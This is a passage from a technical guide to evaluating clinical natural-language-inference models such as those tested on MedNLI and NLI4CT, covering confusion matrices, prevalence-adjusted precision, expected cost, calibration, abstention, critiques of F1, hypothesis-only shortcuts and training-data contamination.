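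How often a model flags notes as containing errors can also change with the language. UltraMedical 70B, a medical model, flagged 59% of the notes in one English set and 20% in its Chinese counterpart, although half the notes in each set contained an error. A hospital that works in two languages should therefore check precision and recall separately for each.

This problem shrinks as accuracy rises. If a model is right on 90% of the faulty notes and 90% of the correct ones, it must get both notes right in at least 80% of pairs. The best models on MedNLI are about that accurate, but many scores on NLI4CT are lower.

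A tester can do something similar on MedNLI after the run by grouping the pairs by premise and counting the premises with all three answers correct. At an accuracy of 0.90, the share of such premises can be anywhere from 70%, if every error falls on a different premise, to 90%, if the errors fall three to a premise. A summary checker has to distinguish between statements about the same patient, and a low share means the model often fails to do so.

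### Contradictions read as "entailment" or as "neutral"

On a test with three labels, a model can mislabel a contradiction as "entailment" or "neutral", and both errors lower recall for contradictions equally. In a tool that checks summaries against patient records, though, their effects are very different. If the model picks "entailment", the tool reports that the record supports a false claim, whereas "neutral" gives the doctor a reason to look, because the tool reports that the record doesn't address the claim.

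Even per-label precision, recall and F1 can fail to distinguish these cases. The two imaginary models below each get 1,281 of MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs right, an accuracy of 90.1%.

| Correct label | Model A: entailment | Model A: neutral | Model A: contradiction | Model B: entailment | Model B: neutral | Model B: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 427 | 47 | 0 | 427 | 0 | 47 |
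| Neutral | 0 | 427 | 47 | 47 | 427 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 47 | 0 | 427 | 0 | 47 | 427 |

For each label, both models have 427 true positives, 47 false positives and 47 false negatives, so every precision, recall and F1 is 90.1%, as is every average of them. But Model A labels 47 claims as supported by the record when the record rules them out, an error Model B never makes. Model B instead labels as supported 47 claims that the record neither supports nor rules out. These are also errors, although some of the claims will turn out to be true.

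Only the confusion matrix shows the difference. If a paper has no room for the matrix, the most useful number to add is the share of contradictions that the model labelled "entailment", which is 9.9% for Model A and 0% for Model B.

Real models make both kinds of error. Romanov and Shivade listed ten representative pairs that most of their 2018 models got wrong, and four of these are contradictions. The models answered "neutral" on three of the four, including one where a heart tracing is abnormal in the premise and normal in the hypothesis. They answered "entailment" on the fourth, where an infant cried at birth in the premise but was stillborn in the hypothesis.

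Both errors also appear in the 2025 test that includes the metformin case, for which Jullien and colleagues reproduced some of the models' reasoning. One reply labelled the metformin case "neutral" because the drug isn't known to protect the kidneys in the long term. That is reasonable, but the reply left out that the patient's kidney disease makes the dose dangerous.

In another item, a 40-year-old woman has a mild fever and pain near one kidney, with no cough. She suspects a kidney infection rather than a lung problem, and the hypothesis is that pneumonia "is ruled out". One reply was "entailment", on the grounds that pneumonia seemed unlikely. The correct label is contradiction, because those findings can't exclude pneumonia without further examination. In a real record, this error could turn a doctor's suspicion into a reason not to order a chest X-ray.

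False contradictions can be dangerous too, because a tool that makes this error could flag a correct diagnosis as a mistake. In one premise, a woman has fever, pain in her side, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her physician suggests a pulled muscle and prescribes no antibiotics. The hypothesis that she has a urinary tract infection follows from the findings, but it was labeled a contradiction in one reply because the physician had said otherwise.

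### Sort the errors by what caused them

Knowing what causes errors can help researchers decide what to fix. Romanov and Shivade sorted their models' errors into numerical reasoning, world knowledge, abbreviations, medical knowledge and negation. In one numerical error, the models didn't conclude that a patient whose oxygen level fell to 81–82% had poor oxygen levels. The researchers also checked whether errors clustered around particular kinds of medical concept, such as symptoms or drugs, and found no clear pattern.

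These categories suited models that had to learn from the training pairs what an abbreviation meant or which values were abnormal. Newer studies sort errors by the reasoning required. For the study of prompts, an expert labelled every NLI4CT test item with one or more of six kinds of reasoning. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 for each kind of reasoning under three of the prompts.

| Kind of reasoning | Items | Self-critique | QuaSAR | Chain of thought |
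|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two stated numbers | 148 | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.824 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 95 | 0.652 | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Recognising synonyms | 223 | 0.798 | 0.711 | 0.778 |
| Knowledge of clinical trials | 131 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.788 |
| General knowledge | 84 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Looking for expected evidence | 121 | 0.805 | 0.727 | 0.809 |

Self-critique trails chain of thought by only two points overall but by 16 on arithmetic, where it also loses its advantage over QuaSAR. With 95 items, the size of these gaps is uncertain, and a single expert assigned the categories, so we don't know how often another expert would have chosen differently. Even so, the arithmetic gap, which the overall score hides, would give a team that needs to check doses reason to avoid the self-critique prompt.

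Some arithmetic items are also less certain than their labels suggest. In the researchers' example, one group of patients receives 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and another receives 0.01 mg per kilogram. The statement to be judged is that everyone in the first group gets a higher dose than anyone in the second. The label is entailment because the researchers assume that patients weigh between 40 and 150 kg, which makes the lowest dose in the first group 1.6 mg and the highest in the second 1.5 mg. But a 170 kg patient in the second group would get 1.7 mg, and a model that rejected entailment for this reason would be marked wrong despite its careful reasoning.

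It also helps to find out whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. In the test with the metformin case, the models usually got the relevant facts right when asked directly, such as that pneumonia could not be completely excluded. Supplying more medical facts in the prompt is therefore unlikely to fix such errors.

Running the model again won't reliably expose these errors either. When the researchers collected ten replies per item, an average of 87% gave the same label, although most of those labels were wrong. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) responded with a system that first decides what kind of reasoning a pair requires and then routes it accordingly.

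### Separate trivial mistakes from dangerous ones

Errors with the same cause can differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Romanov and Shivade's "world knowledge" category includes both the infant wrongly accepted as stillborn and a pair in which the models labelled "the patient had not travelled recently" as following from "No known sick contacts". The second mistake would rarely matter, but both lower the score by the same amount.

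Language models can also misjudge severity. In one item from the 2025 test, the premise lists the side effects seen in 70 trial patients. Twenty had pain where the drug was injected and three had heart attacks. The hypothesis is that injection-site pain posed the highest risk to patients. One model agreed because pain had the highest percentage. On items of this kind, which require weighing an outcome's likelihood and severity, OpenAI's o3 got none right with either prompt, and no model exceeded 27%. Some labels in this small test are debatable, but the reply to the heart attack item was clearly wrong. A tool that summarised trial results this way would emphasise injection-site pain over heart attacks.

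No automatic score identifies such errors, so clinicians have to read them. At two minutes per error, a clinician could read all the MedNLI errors of a model with 0.90 accuracy in under five hours. Two clinicians should review the errors independently, without knowing which model produced which answers, and start with the contradictions that a model labelled "entailment".

Reviewers should first ask whether the answer is wrong. *Med-V1* (2026), a paper on small models that judge whether a source supports a biomedical claim, divides apparent errors into four types: the model's answer is also acceptable, the claim is bad, the model lacks knowledge, or its reasoning fails. Only the last two are failures of the model. Reviewing only the errors doesn't replace the label audit described earlier, but it keeps disputed pairs from being counted as dangerous errors.

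For each true failure, the clinicians then record what would happen if a colleague relied on the answer. Three grades are probably enough: no effect on care, extra work or delay, and possible harm to the patient. They should write an example of each grade before they start, because "possible harm" can otherwise cover almost anything. The stillborn infant example would clearly belong in the highest grade if the note were about a living child's care, and the travel history example would usually belong in the lowest.

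This gives a count of potentially harmful errors to report beside the confusion matrix. Even if the clinicians find none among MedNLI's 474 contradictions, the true rate on similar pairs could be about 0.6%, or one in 160.

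## Recompute the score for the case mix and costs of the clinic

The two imaginary models in the previous section each find 90% of MedNLI's contradictions and wrongly flag 5% of the other pairs. A third of MedNLI's pairs are contradictions, so these rates give a precision and an F1 of about 0.90. In a clinic, contradictions may be much rarer. Suppose a tool with the same rates checks 10,000 pairs, of which 2% are contradictions. It finds 180 of the 200 contradictions, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 pairs. Its precision is therefore 180/670, or 0.27, and its F1 is 0.41.

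### Why precision falls

Recall depends only on the contradictions, and the false-alarm rate depends only on the other pairs. As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, a change in the mix therefore leaves both rates alone. Precision does change, because flags come from both groups. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the prevalence (here, the share of pairs that are contradictions), then

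Precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1. The table applies both formulas to the same tool, with r = 0.90 and f = 0.05.

| Prevalence of contradictions | Precision | F1 | False alarms per contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
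| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 27% | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 | 5.5 |

To get back to 90% precision at a prevalence of 2%, the tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. MedNLI's test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. It has 948 pairs that aren't contradictions, and a tool with that rate would wrongly flag only about two of them.

Real hospital records show the same effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, used OpenAI's o3 to check 1,000 radiology reports for internal contradictions. The reports came from MIMIC-III, the database MedNLI draws on. One report, for example, described a calcified vessel in the right thalamus but placed it in the left thalamus in its conclusion. With a single prompt, the model flagged about 190 reports, and doctors confirmed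 an error in only 12 of them, a precision of 6%.

The researchers then split the work into three steps. A small model removed headers and other clutter, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 rechecked each one. This produced 88 flags, 14 of them correct (16%). The last step removed false alarms, such as a flag on a liver described as having both "normal morphology" and numerous lesions. The two findings are consistent because "normal morphology" describes the organ's overall shape. At $3 per human review, the total cost per confirmed error fell from about $49 to $19.

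The three-step system wrongly flagged 74 of nearly 1,000 reports, a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%. On a balanced test set, with errors in half the reports, that rate would give a precision of 93% if the system missed no errors. Its actual recall is unknown because the doctors reviewed only flagged reports.

### When the error rates change too

The formulas assume that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the clinic as on the test. Recall will probably be lower if the clinic's contradictions are subtler than MedNLI's. Kim and colleagues raise a similar concern that artificial errors inserted into test reports may not resemble the errors radiologists make. Diagnostic tests also tend to have higher recall and higher false-alarm rates in studies where the disease is more common, possibly because the patients in those studies are sicker.

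The false-alarm rate can also change with the mix of entailments and neutral pairs among the pairs that aren't contradictions. On MedNLI, that mix is half and half, but in a hospital summary, most claims are supported. Suppose the 10,000 pairs consist of 9,000 entailments, 800 neutral pairs and 200 contradictions. The imaginary Model A raises false alarms only on neutral pairs and Model B only on entailments, each at a rate of 9.9%.

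| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found (of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 79 | 892 |
| Precision | 69% | 17% |
| F1 for contradiction | 0.78 | 0.28 |

These two models had identical precision, recall and F1 on MedNLI. But Model A loses its advantage if doctors also check every claim labelled "neutral", because it gives that label to 892 supported claims. The 20 contradictions it misses are also more dangerous, because it labels them "entailment".

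A tester should divide each row of the full confusion matrix by its total, then multiply it by the number of pairs the clinic expects with that row's label. Opitz describes a similar correction that treats all labels as equally common, which helps compare results from tests with different label mixes.

The clinic has to estimate its case mix from its own records. If clinicians label 500 claims and find 10 contradictions, the estimated prevalence is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 1% and 3.6%. For the tool in the first example, that means a precision between 15% and 40%.

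### Put a cost on each kind of error

Expected cost multiplies the number of each kind of error by its cost and adds the results:

Expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that the ordinary error rate is a special case of expected cost in which all errors cost the same.

This example uses GPT-4o-mini with the two prompts from the previous section. With self-critique, the model missed 8% of the false statements and rejected 35% of the true ones, compared with 31% and 17% with QuaSAR. The table applies these rates to 1,000 statements, of which 20 are false. One unit of cost is a doctor's time spent on one false alarm.

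| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 1.6 | 345 | 361 | 425 |
| QuaSAR | 6.2 | 165 | 227 | 477 |
| No tool | 20 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

If a miss costs 50 units, self-critique costs less than QuaSAR. If a miss costs 10 units, QuaSAR costs less than self-critique, but using neither prompt costs the least. Neither F1 nor accuracy on a balanced test would show this.

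A clinic can choose with only a rough estimate of what a miss costs. In this example, using no tool is cheapest if a miss costs less than about 12 units, QuaSAR is cheapest between 12 and 39, and self-critique is cheapest from 39 to about 400. Above that, it would be cheapest for a doctor to check every statement.

With three labels, each kind of error in the confusion matrix can have its own cost. For example, labelling a contradiction "entailment" can cost more than labelling it "neutral". For this reason, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks, with costs that reflect the task as closely as possible.

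### What the β in Fβ assumes

Fβ is a version of F1 that can give misses more weight than false alarms:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In the Fβ formula, a false negative has β² times the weight of a false positive, so F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm and F3 nine times. People often describe β as the importance of recall relative to precision, which can wrongly suggest weights of two and three.

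Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found 13,531 PubMed records that mention the F1 score, but only 88 that mention F2 and two that mention F3. They tested the measure on four imaginary cancer tests. A doctor who would order a biopsy when the risk of cancer is 10% accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The last column applies that ratio to 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have cancer.

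| Test | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 800 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 40% | 0.51 | 500 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 490 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 53% | 0.48 | 442 |

F1 is highest for the test with the highest cost. F3 ranks the tests correctly here, but a poor choice of β is not the only problem. When prevalence drops to 12.5%, F3 is still higher for the extremely sensitive test (0.72) than for the sensitive one (0.71), although the sensitive test now has the lower cost (462.5 against 475).

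Rearranging the formula shows why:

1/Fβ = 1 + (β²FN + FP) / ((1 + β²)TP)

The numerator is the expected cost when a miss costs β² times as much as a false alarm. Fβ divides that cost by the number of true positives, so finding more cancers improves the score twice, by reducing misses and by increasing true positives. Using Fβ therefore assumes that the cost per case found is what matters, but a clinic bears the total cost.

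### Turn confidence into a threshold

Many tools can produce a probability with each label. A clinic can then choose a threshold and flag every pair whose probability of contradiction exceeds it. If a miss is c times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 1/(1 + c), which is 10% when c is 9.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that clinicians should set the threshold on medical grounds rather than to maximise a statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. At 10%, the model identified 414 of 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones.

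A threshold set this way works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the pairs given a probability of 10% really are contradictions. Probabilities that are right for MedNLI will be too high for a clinic where contradictions are rare. If the error rates stay the same, the correction is

clinic odds = test odds × (clinic prevalence odds / test prevalence odds)

where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). With a third of pairs contradictions on the test and 2% in the clinic, a probability of 50% becomes about 4%, and one of 90% becomes 27%.

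### Getting a confidence score from a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. A tester can also read the probability the model assigned to the label's token, if the provider exposes it, or run the model on the same pair several times and count how often the answers agree.

Token probability distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in a test of nine models from 2024. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) used 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams and measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and token probability between 0.71 and 0.87. Token probabilities may be less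 useful for models that reason first, because the reasoning determines the label before they write it.

Agreement between runs may not show whether an answer is correct. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B had an agreement-based confidence of 1.000 but an accuracy of 80.3% on closed questions about medical images. The study also found that rewording the request for confidence did not reliably improve calibration.

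Newer models are better calibrated, though still imperfectly. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models for their confidence on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

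| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more overconfident. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this error is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would typically show an error of 0.02 or more on 100 questions.

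Models may also look better on exam questions than on clinical writing. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explained radiology findings to patients. Their confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy, and they presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence.

Temperature scaling can correct much of the overconfidence with little computation. It uses labelled examples to choose a higher temperature for the token probabilities, which makes them less extreme without changing the predicted label. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found that temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in two small open models. An evaluator could choose the temperature using MedNLI's development pairs, then apply the prevalence correction above.

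### Let the model abstain

A tool can also pass uncertain pairs to a person. This differs from answering "neutral", which is a claim that the text leaves the question open. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that even accurate medical models often fail to abstain when they should, and that an explicit option to abstain helped more than a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

Abstention raises accuracy on the questions a model still answers, but people have to handle the others. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study of exam questions, GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers above its best token-probability threshold. The published rates imply that about 28% of its answers fell below that threshold and that two thirds of those were correct. The researchers chose the threshold on the same questions they used to measure the result, so the threshold would probably do slightly worse on new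 questions.

A weak model may have to withhold many more answers to avoid errors. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a model's confidence and withholds answers below 0.7. The system withheld at least 97% of the wrong answers, up from about 55% for the unadjusted model, but the share of questions answered fell from 54% to 10%. The adjustment hardly changed which answers the model was most confident about, so a stricter threshold on the original scores would have had much the same effect. Any report of accuracy with abstention should therefore include the share of cases answered.

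Conformal prediction, another option, gives a set of possible labels. Its cut-off is chosen on labelled examples so that the set contains the correct label at a fixed rate, such as 90%. A set containing both "entailment" and "neutral" would go to a doctor. Mariya's sets reached their target rates, but at the 90% target the better model's sets included 63% of the answer options on English questions. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled examples, so it can fail if prevalence changes.

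### The dispute over F1

Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures for medical prediction models, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first criterion requires that a model get its best expected score by using the correct probabilities. The second requires that a measure either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the costs of errors. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reaches the same conclusion.

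ADNEX shows how F1 can fail the first criterion. The model's original probabilities were too low, and correcting them lowered its F1 at the 10% threshold. This happened because more patients had predicted probabilities above the threshold, which raised recall but lowered precision.

Critics disagree about what should replace F1. The table shows how the main candidates score the contradiction detector from the start of this section.

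| Measure | MedNLI (33.3% contradictions) | Clinic (2% contradictions) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for contradiction | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Net benefit, if a miss costs 9 false alarms | 0.296 (maximum 0.333) | 0.013 (maximum 0.020) |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the correct labels and the model's answers:

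MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when a model does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco and Jurman (2025), in *Comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance”*, give the example of a model that finds 90 of 94 positives but only one of six negatives. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is 0.135. They concede that MCC is undefined for a model that gives every case the same label. MCC also changes with prevalence and does not account for costs.

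Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other pairs that the model correctly leaves unflagged. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' output, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. That is useful for comparing tests with different case mixes, but it means that readers can't infer the clinic's 490 false alarms from the score of 0.925.

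Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false alarms according to their relative cost:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where N is the number of cases and t is the threshold. If a miss costs nine false alarms, t is 10% and each false alarm cancels a ninth of a true positive. In the clinic, the detector's 180 true positives and 490 false alarms are then worth as much as 126 contradictions found with no false alarms. It is worth using despite its F1 of 0.41. If both errors cost the same, its net benefit is negative, and the clinic would be better off without it. For a given set of cases and costs, net benefit always ranks models in the same order as expected cost.

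F1 ignores true negatives, which don't matter in some tasks. Nobody judges a search engine by the millions of irrelevant pages it left out. Van Calster and colleagues accept this for some non-medical uses but argue that true negatives generally do matter in medicine, where sparing a healthy patient unnecessary treatment has value. Their objection is weaker than it seems, because expected cost also uses only misses and false alarms. F1's more serious faults are that it gives these errors fixed weights and divides by true positives.

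F*, a transformation of F1 intended to be easier to interpret, equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). In the clinic example, the detector correctly identified 26% of the pairs that were either flagged or truly contradictory. Assel and Vickers doubt that this helps, and F* still weights false positives and false negatives equally. In their review of F1, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) find little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean but still recommend ways to use the measure effectively.

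The best practical argument for F1 is that the organisers of a public benchmark can't know the prevalence or costs at any particular clinic. F1 for each label is then a reasonable summary, provided the confusion matrix accompanies it. A clinic can apply its own case mix and costs to the matrix, which it can't do with F1 alone.

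## Test whether the score can be earned without reading the note

A clinic can apply a model's MedNLI error rates to its own cases only if the model chose its labels by comparing each hypothesis with its premise. A model can also label a pair correctly because the wording of the hypothesis alone indicates the label, or because the pair was in its training data.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

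Herlihy and Rudinger built the classifier in the worked confusion matrix to test how well the wording of the hypotheses predicts the labels. They trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in MedNLI's training hypotheses. Its accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Romanov and Shivade had already reported 61.9% for a similar classifier, which reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, so labels are about as easy to guess from doctors' hypotheses as from crowdworkers'.

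A stronger model can score higher using the hypotheses alone. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), T5-XXL, a large model fine-tuned only on hypotheses, reached 70.9% on SNLI and 64.2% on MNLI. Similar gains on MedNLI would put the hypothesis-only score between about 66% and 73%.

FastText got 532 test pairs wrong. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 makes only 142 errors, so it gets at least 390 of those 532 right. It must therefore get some of its answers from the premise or from memory.

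To find the clues, Herlihy and Rudinger ranked words by how much more often they occur with one label than chance would predict. Words such as "possible", "frequent" and "comorbidities" are associated with entailment. "Smoking", "obesity" and "statin" are associated with neutral hypotheses, and phrases such as "normal creatinine" and "no history of cancer" with contradictions. Even "smoking", the most common word on the lists, occurs in only 0.42% of neutral training hypotheses, or about 16 sentences, so the classifier's score must come from many weak clues. Hypotheses average between five and six words for every label, so length is not one of the clues.

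### Three writing habits

The word lists suggested that the doctors had a habitual way of writing hypotheses for each label. To test this, Herlihy and Rudinger added the premises back and searched all 14,049 pairs for three patterns. They matched medical terms to MeSH, a hierarchy of subject headings in which a longer code means a narrower term. Diabetes mellitus (C19.246), for example, falls under endocrine system disease (C19).

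| Habit | Example | Intended label | Share of matching pairs with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a specific term with a general one | Clindamycin becomes "antibiotic" | Entailment | 45.2% |
| Suggest a plausible cause | Altered mental status is put down to a drug overdose | Neutral | 57.8% |
| Say that everything is fine | A condition in the premise is denied or called normal | Contradiction | 83.8% |

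The last figure is easy to misread. It means that 83.8% of the pairs matching the "everything is fine" pattern are contradictions, which leaves open how many contradictions match it. The published test statistic allows an estimate. For N matching pairs with shares p_i of the three labels,

χ² = 3N × Σ(p_i − 1/3)²

The reported χ² is 874.71, so N is between about 740 and 760, depending on how the other 16.2% divide between entailment and neutral. These pairs make up about 5% of the dataset and include only about 13% of all contradictions. The search probably missed many more, because it required the same MeSH term in both sentences.

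Normal findings are unusual in intensive care patients, so in MedNLI the word "normal" is a good clue that a sentence is false. In an outpatient clinic, where most results are normal, a classifier that had learned this clue would flag correct statements as false.

### What AFLite removes

Herlihy and Rudinger then tried to separate the pairs that are easy to guess from the rest. They used AFLite, a filtering algorithm that Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. It works in rounds:

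1. Represent each hypothesis as the average of its words' vectors (lists of numbers that encode how words are used).
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random sample of 5,620 pairs, and have each one label the pairs outside its sample.
3. Score each pair by the share of these attempts that gave the correct label.
4. Move up to 500 of the highest-scoring pairs, all with scores of at least 0.75, to the "easy" subset, and start again with the remainder.

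The process stops when fewer than 500 pairs qualify or fewer than 5,620 remain. The remaining pairs form the "difficult" subset. The researchers also ran a second version of the filter on premises and hypotheses together. The table gives fastText's results on the test set and, in brackets, the score for always choosing a subset's most common label.

| Input to the filter and to fastText | Full test set | Easy | Difficult |
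|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 0.63 (0.33) | 0.65 (0.35) | 0.40 (0.37) |
| Premise and hypothesis | 0.51 (0.33) | 0.55 (0.48) | 0.40 (0.37) |

After filtering, fastText's score without the premise falls from 63% to 40%, barely above the 37% for always giving one label. Part of that fall is expected, because the filter removed pairs that linear classifiers could label from averaged word vectors, and fastText is also a linear classifier of averaged word vectors.

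FastText also did worse with the premise than without it, so it evidently could not compare the two sentences. The experiment shows that MedNLI's hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not how much a model that can compare the sentences relies on those clues.

The size of the difficult subset is also unclear. The three hypothesis-only scores are consistent with each other only if about a tenth of the test pairs are difficult, but the stopping rule should have left more than a third of the dataset in the subset. Herlihy and Rudinger published the pair IDs, so anyone with access to MedNLI can count them before using the subset.

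A current model's score on the difficult subset would also be hard to interpret. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on four general datasets with a range of models as the filter. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Stronger filters also left a higher share of pairs that annotators had disagreed on.

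These filters used both sentences, so a filter that uses only the hypothesis may select fewer disputed pairs. We can't confirm this with MedNLI because each pair has only one label. If a model scores lower on MedNLI's difficult subset, it could be because the model had relied on clues in the hypothesis, the medicine is harder, or more of the labels are wrong.

### Do prompted models guess too?

A zero-shot model has not learned the doctors' habits from MedNLI unless the dataset was in its training data. It may have learned similar habits elsewhere, since Herlihy and Rudinger found that many of MedNLI's patterns are medical versions of those in SNLI. Nobody appears to have published a test of a current language model on MedNLI with the premises removed.

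The closest evidence is older and concerns general text. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the premises in a general NLI set with unrelated ones. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from the premise that he was governor of Texas, but not from the premise that he lived there. The three models tested, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they already classified the hypothesis as true.

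This bias should matter less on MedNLI, where a hypothesis such as "patient has abnormal lfts" is about an unnamed patient and can't be true in general. The risk is greater on BioNLI because the true hypotheses there are published conclusions, which a model may have memorized.

A model's score without the premise has to be compared with chance, because a drop from its full score doesn't show that the hypotheses contain no giveaways. Scores on MedNLI drop from about 90% to 63% without the premise, yet its labels are still easy to guess. Some newer test sets come with a hypothesis-only check. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply without the premise and concludes that the hypotheses contain no giveaways, but the fall alone can't establish that.

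### How MedNLI could reach a model's training data

PhysioNet's access rules make it less likely that a web crawler has collected MedNLI, but the pairs have also spread through other datasets. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Instruction Tuning in Biomedical Language Processing*, Rohanian, Nouriborji and Clifton (2024) included MedNLI's training pairs in a collection of about 200,000 medical instructions and answers, and their paper links to the collection on Hugging Face, a public site for models and data. Llama 2 scored 37.2% on MedNLI before training on the collection, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 89.5% afterwards.

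Any later model trained on such a collection has in effect been fine-tuned on MedNLI, even if its developers never saw the test pairs, so calling its score "zero-shot" would be misleading. Before comparing a small medical model such as MediPhi with a general one, it is worth checking what the medical model was trained on.

Benchmark examples can also get into training data through translations and papers that quote them. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that contamination can happen after a model's release. A tester could cause it by sending MedNLI pairs to a service that trains on its users' prompts.

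Some models have memorized parts of the clinical notes that MedNLI's premises come from. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave models 50 tokens from a document and checked whether the continuation matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. On MIMIC-III notes, it matched in 15.32% of cases for Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained further on clinical text, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2. PhysioNet lists MedNLI among the datasets used to evaluate Me-LLaMA.

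Knowing the note doesn't reveal the label, because the doctors wrote the hypotheses separately, and it could even lower the score. A model that remembers from the rest of the note that a patient had a cough may answer "entailment" when the single sentence it was given supports only "neutral".

### What contamination tests can and can't detect

The most direct test is to search the training data for runs of words from the benchmark. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, but this requires access to the training data and can miss rephrased items. On MedNLI, a 13-word match would nearly always come from the premise, since the hypotheses are short. It would show that the training data included the hospital note, but not that it included the premise paired with its hypothesis.

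Completion probes require access only to the model. The tester gives the model the first half of an item and compares its continuation with the real second half. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, found almost no overlap in any of the models it evaluated. But a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question. MedNLI's hypotheses are also too short to cut in half, so the tester would have to give the premise and label and ask for the exact hypothesis, and some matches would be lucky guesses.

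In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) show that such matches can be misleading evidence of memorisation. They gave twelve current models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked for the questions. The best two recovered about a quarter of them. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successes. Both judged that 107 could be inferred from the choices, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied.

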